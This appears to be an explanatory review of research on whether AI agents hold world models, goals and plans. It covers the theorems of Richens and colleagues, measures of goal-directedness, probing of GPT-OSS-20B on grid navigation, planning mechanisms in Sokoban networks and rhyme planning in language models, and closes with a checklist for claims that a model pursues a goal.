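Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe the current one. It can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and faces transition probabilities that never change. Given a goal and the history so far, the agent picks an action without any randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem assumes that for every such goal, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. An observer can then use its choices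 to estimate the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose again that trying to go east from A succeeds with probability 0.7, and that the observer doesn't know this. The agent has to try the door ten times, returning to A between attempts. It can bet that it will get through at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. A perfect agent takes the second bet for every $r$ up to 6 and switches to the first at 7. From the switch, the observer learns that the median number of successes is 7, and dividing by ten gives an estimate within about 0.07 of the true probability. With a hundred attempts, the error shrinks to about 0.007. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, so the observer learns less from its choices.

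Long goals can make up for frequent failure. For the sticking door, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but on goals of depth 10,001, gives an error of at most 0.02. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as goals got longer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe the whole state.

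The bound is useless when $n = 1$, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for agents that are competent only at goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is more likely to work. If east leads to B with probability 0.9 and south with probability 0.2, it goes east. It would also go east if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, so an observer can't recover the probabilities from its choices.

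Even for far-sighted agents, the theorem doesn't show that the model is an internal state the agent consults, because the observer assembles the model from the agent's choices across many goals. An enormous table with a good action for every goal and history would meet all the assumptions, although nothing in it would represent the probability of getting through the door. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan. No real network could store such a table for a rich environment, so a capable agent probably computes its choices from something more compact. This is a reasonable guess about engineering, but it still needs to be checked with the internal tests.

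### The case for judging from outside

The enormous table would also pass any devaluation test whose new goal it listed. Daniel Dennett would see no reason to deny that it has goals, since his *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This view is stronger than it may seem, because outcome devaluation also tests only behaviour.

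MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They imagine agents that pursue a given goal with different levels of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting one predicts the real behaviour than random guessing does. For a mouse that goes left or right towards some cheese and gets it 80% of the time, the score is

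$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A system that can't affect the outcome scores zero.

A mouse acting out of habit would also score 0.69 as long as nothing changed. If the cheese has spoiled on half the trials and there is better food on the other side, the habitual mouse goes to the good food half the time, and its score for the goal of getting good food falls to zero. But it still scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching cheese, spoiled or not. The measure can separate habits from goals only if the researcher includes the right trials and considers the right goals.

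Poor performance may also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{best with its abilities} - \text{random}}.$$

They estimated those abilities from simpler tasks. In one experiment, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that they could repeat. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and their ranking was similar across tasks. The models date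 from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Everitt and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt. They also concede that one of their additional metrics, the number of measurements a model takes, can't distinguish deliberate behaviour from habit, because a language model can get stuck repeating itself. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent theories attribute habits to repetition, so the model's repetition may be more than a technical problem.

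### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not determine what it will do in another. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works. Patients do well 60% of the time with the first and 40% with the second. Doctors then start giving everyone another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit all the earlier data. Under one model, the first treatment will now succeed 80% of the time and the second 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. An AI with the same goal in both cases would therefore choose the first treatment under one model and the second under the other.

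Behaviour is still useful evidence despite this result, since Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out some choices. But the observer may need to look inside the agent or test it under the new conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes for this kind of reason.

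Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. If a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way it runs, random running is a perfect strategy for reaching the black hole. Behaviour also doesn't show whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Examining a system's internals is also problematic, because two systems may implement the same goal differently. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights couldn't identify which task each had learned. They also cite evidence that mice track their progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself.

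The animal tests answer some of this. Running towards the black hole is no evidence of a goal, because there is no contingency. To find out whether a mouse wants cheddar in particular, we can feed it cheddar until it is full and see whether it still works for other cheeses. Each test separates only the descriptions it was designed to separate, and nobody could test every description. That is a good reason to state a goal claim narrowly, but the mouse's response to the cheddar doesn't depend on the observer.

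The failed classifiers show only that those two tasks left no signature in the weights that the classifiers could find across many networks. An intervention doesn't require a common signature, because it tests one network at a time. If editing a state that tracks progress towards the cheese changes the mouse's route, and devaluing the cheese removes that effect, we have evidence of a goal in that mouse, even if another mouse's brain works differently.

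## Comparing an agent's choices with its decoded map

An agent that moves away from its target may not be pursuing it, or may be pursuing it with an inaccurate map. Arghal and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They decoded the model's map of a grid from its activations, worked out the best moves on that map, and checked whether the model made them.

### Turned grids and useless keys

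The model received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from empty spaces to mazes. On average, 86.9% of its moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest path. The figure was 100% on empty grids and 66.6% in mazes.

Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't just favour certain directions. But a simple rule, such as stepping towards the goal unless a wall is in the way, would pass this test too. Such a rule would also do worse as walls were added.

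In a more informative experiment, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. After the researchers removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. Removing the door resembles contingency degradation, because the key no longer helped. The drop suggests that the model had fetched the key mostly to open the door. The remaining 17% may partly reflect the instructions, which explained keys at length even when there was no door.

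In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. To show that the key attracted the model, we would need to know how often it took the same path when the key wasn't there.

### What the map probe can read

The map probe predicted what was on a given square from the square's coordinates and the model's activations on the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. These scores mean little without a baseline, since labelling the outer ring of an empty 11×11 grid as wall and everything else as open is right for 119 of the 121 squares.

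The probe's estimates of the agent's and goal's positions are better evidence. Even on 15×15 grids, they were off by less than two steps on average, while two random squares inside the outer wall are about 8.6 steps apart. The activations therefore contain at least a rough map of the positions that matter most.

A linear probe scored only 39.1% on 11×11 grids, from which Arghal and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. That doesn't follow. For activations $h$ and a square $(x, y)$, the linear probe's score for "goal" is

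$$w \cdot h + ux + vy + b.$$

The activations add the same amount to every square's score, so the highest-scoring square is the same corner in every grid. Suppose the model stored the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers, $x_G$ and $y_G$. The probe would need a score that peaks at the goal, such as

$$-(x - x_G)^2 - (y - y_G)^2,$$

but this contains the products $x\,x_G$ and $y\,y_G$, which a linear probe can't compute, just as it couldn't compute disc colours in Othello-GPT. It would fail even though the encoding was perfectly linear.

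A fair test would use probes that predict $x_G$ and $y_G$ directly from the activations. Arghal and colleagues did train probes to predict the distance to the goal, which doesn't require matching coordinates. Before reasoning, the linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.42 and the probe with a hidden layer had 0.40.

### Mistakes that look sensible

Arghal and colleagues then computed the best moves on the decoded map, with the agent and the goal each placed on their most likely square. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

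The true grid, however, predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, 86.9% to 82.5%. The published rates also let us work out how often a move was optimal on only one of the two:

| Grid size | Optimal only on the true grid | Optimal only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 8.6% of moves | 1.3% |
| 15×15 | 13.1% | 12.8% |

If the model acted on the decoded map, moves that fit only the decoded map or only the true grid should mostly fit the decoded map. On small grids they overwhelmingly fit the true grid, and on the largest they fit each about equally often. This is probably because the full grid is in the prompt and the model can access it through attention, so the blurry map decoded at the end of the prompt may play little part in the choice.

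When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, so this score needs its own baseline.

The 57.9% needs one too, because a wrong map will make some wrong moves right by luck. Here is an invented example. On an open grid, the goal is to the right of the agent and below it, so moving left or up is a mistake. Suppose the decoded map puts the goal on the correct side with probability $p$, separately for left-right and up-down, and that the agent's mistakes have nothing to do with the map. A mistaken step to the left is optimal on the decoded map whenever the map puts the goal on the left. The share of mistakes that look sensible by luck is therefore

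$$1 - p.$$

If the decoded map is no better than a coin toss, about 50% of the mistakes would look sensible on it by luck. On the real 15×15 grids, about 83% of the truly optimal moves were also optimal on the decoded map. Using that as $p$ gives 17%, far below the 60.1% that Arghal and colleagues found. But 17% is probably too low, since the decoded map may be worst in the positions that confuse the model. If the map is close to a coin toss there, luck explains most of the 60.1%. Moving the decoded positions by the same distance in random directions, then counting the mistakes that still looked sensible, would give a better estimate.

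Even a result well above chance wouldn't show that the map caused the mistakes, because the probe may be detecting the move that the model is already likely to make. Most moves in the training data go towards the goal, so the likely move is a clue to where the goal is. When that move is wrong, the probe could put the goal on the wrong side, and the mistake would then look optimal on the decoded map.

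The decoded map also can't explain why the model errs in one run and not in another. The prompt contains only the current grid, so each time the model is on a given square of that grid, its activations before reasoning are the same, and so is the map decoded from them. The model may still choose different moves because it samples its words with some randomness. The map could at most explain why the model makes more mistakes on some squares than on others.

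Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's move by copying in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. None of the 456 single-layer edits changed the move. Editing all layers at once did change it, but replacing the activations in every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The model may have other copies of the information, but there is no causal evidence yet that it acts on this map.

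### What happens during the reasoning

A follow-up by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked at the same model on a single 9×9 grid with a key and a door. They measured how much value the model gave up by not taking the best action for its decoded beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[V(s, a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[V(s, a)].$$

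Here $q$ gives the decoded probability of each state $s$, $a$ is the chosen action, and $V(s,a)$ is the value of the state that $a$ leads to from $s$. The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded location became much less precise during that reasoning, so a more precise map can't explain the smaller gap.

The values are a weak point because Okcu and colleagues inferred them from the model's own choices, and the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper also gives three examples that don't depend on these values. In each, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately, so a wrong map is a poor explanation of those mistakes.

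They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice followed the inserted text, while the activation edits they tried had little effect. For this model, the written reasoning is a better place to look for the cause of a move than the map decoded at the end of the prompt.

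### Decoding a plan

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves, all at once, from the activations at three tokens. Using activations from after the model's reasoning, this decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before it. The activations from before reasoning worked better for longer sequences, but the decoder got the first seven moves right only 3.8% of the time.

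That is far above the 0.006% expected from picking each move at random, but random moves are too weak a baseline. Short routes rarely reverse, and many run straight for several steps. Guessing between the two directions a route uses would get seven moves right about 0.8% of the time. The decoder might also infer a likely route from the rough positions of the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues argue against this because a larger decoder did no better, but the larger decoder may have overfitted, since there were only 3,000 training routes.

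The low scores aren't good evidence against planning either. In the follow-up, the model's forced choice at the end of its reasoning always matched the move it made, so its next move was already fixed by then. The decoder gets this move right only two times in three, so it misses information that the model has. The experiment shows that some information about the next few moves is present, but not whether the model chose those moves by comparing where they led.

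### Box-pushing networks that look ahead

The best causal evidence of planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learn from rewards, without a built-in model of the game, and update their internal state several times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes predicted these far more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw board. When the network got extra time before its first move, the decoded plan matched its later actions more closely.

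Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route. They edited the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and the first step of the long route as one it would. Editing the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The edit marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest.

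A probe can decode an agent's plan even when editing that plan rarely changes what the agent does. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a probe for the agent's future directions was fairly accurate. But on hard levels, edits based on that probe changed the agent's actions as intended only 7.1% of the time, while edits to the boxes' directions succeeded 49.3% of the time, which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

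*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies much of the mechanism. Parts of the network's state hold one number per square, and a high number in the part for "right" means a box on that square will go right. The weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

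Erasing what these parts had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other parts lowered it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10×10 levels, but multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. That edit changes how the network gets from one square to the next, so it is much better evidence of dynamics than decoding a list of future moves.

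The networks have a plan and use it, but it isn't clear that they choose between plans by comparing the value of their outcomes. The 2024 study looked for such a comparison and didn't find one. Later work found competition between paths, which may serve a similar function, but nobody has shown that a path's strength represents how good its outcome would be.

### Planned rhymes and planned code

Language models have a shorter-range version of this ability. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhymes before it writes the second line of a couplet. After a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts that replacing the planned word put the new word into the line in 70% of 25 poems, and that the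 edit worked only at the line break.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why predicting a later word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. A probe could predict the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the program doesn't plan. They say a model plans only if it has an internal state that causes it to write both the later word and the words that prepare for it.

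The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 met both conditions on a simple task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant", and suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In couplets, the model aimed for a rhyme but did little to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

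Other models encode information that they don't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. Swapping those activations changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line instead. Jacopin also found that edits at the line break had no effect in two smaller models. GPT-OSS-20B may likewise not use its decoded grid map.

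Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied longer tasks, where a coding model carries out a list of instructions. They could read the next operation, such as checking for palindromes, from the state of a small set of attention heads several tokens before the model started writing it. When they inserted this state while the model was writing in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation in up to 96% of cases. The state therefore represents the operation rather than particular words.

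However, it doesn't seem to persist by itself. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions partway through an operation, the model switched to a different operation. If GPT-OSS-20B rereads its grid in the same way, that would explain why the true grid predicts its moves so well. The coding experiments still don't test the value of outcomes, because the prompt lists the operations and gives no basis for preferring one to another.

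### A checklist for goal claims

The questions below apply to any claim that a model pursues a goal. An answer of "untested" limits what the claim can cover, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the goal.

| Question | What to look for | GPT-OSS-20B on grids | Sokoban networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the goal, and where does the claim apply? | A named outcome and a stated range of situations | Reaching a marked square on small, fully visible grids | Putting boxes on targets |
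| Would a simple rule do as well? | A comparison with that rule on the same tasks | Not compared | Unlikely on hard levels, where greedy pushes fail |
| Does the agent drop an action that no longer helps? | The action becomes rarer when it stops bringing the outcome | Mostly: key pick-ups fell from 100% to 17% | Partly: plans change when walls appear |
| Does the agent change course when the outcome loses its value? | Devaluation, with predictions left unchanged | Untested | Untested |
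| Does a decoded map or plan beat a fair floor? | A baseline that uses only the input and simple habits | Yes for rough positions, unclear for plans | Yes, against the raw board |
| Do mistakes fit the decoded map more often than luck allows? | Maps with errors of the same size in random directions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Does editing the map or plan change the choice to match? | Success well above that of random edits | No, for single layers | Yes |
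| Does the agent compare outcomes before choosing? | An edit to one outcome's value changes the choice | Untested | Competing paths found, but no comparison of values |
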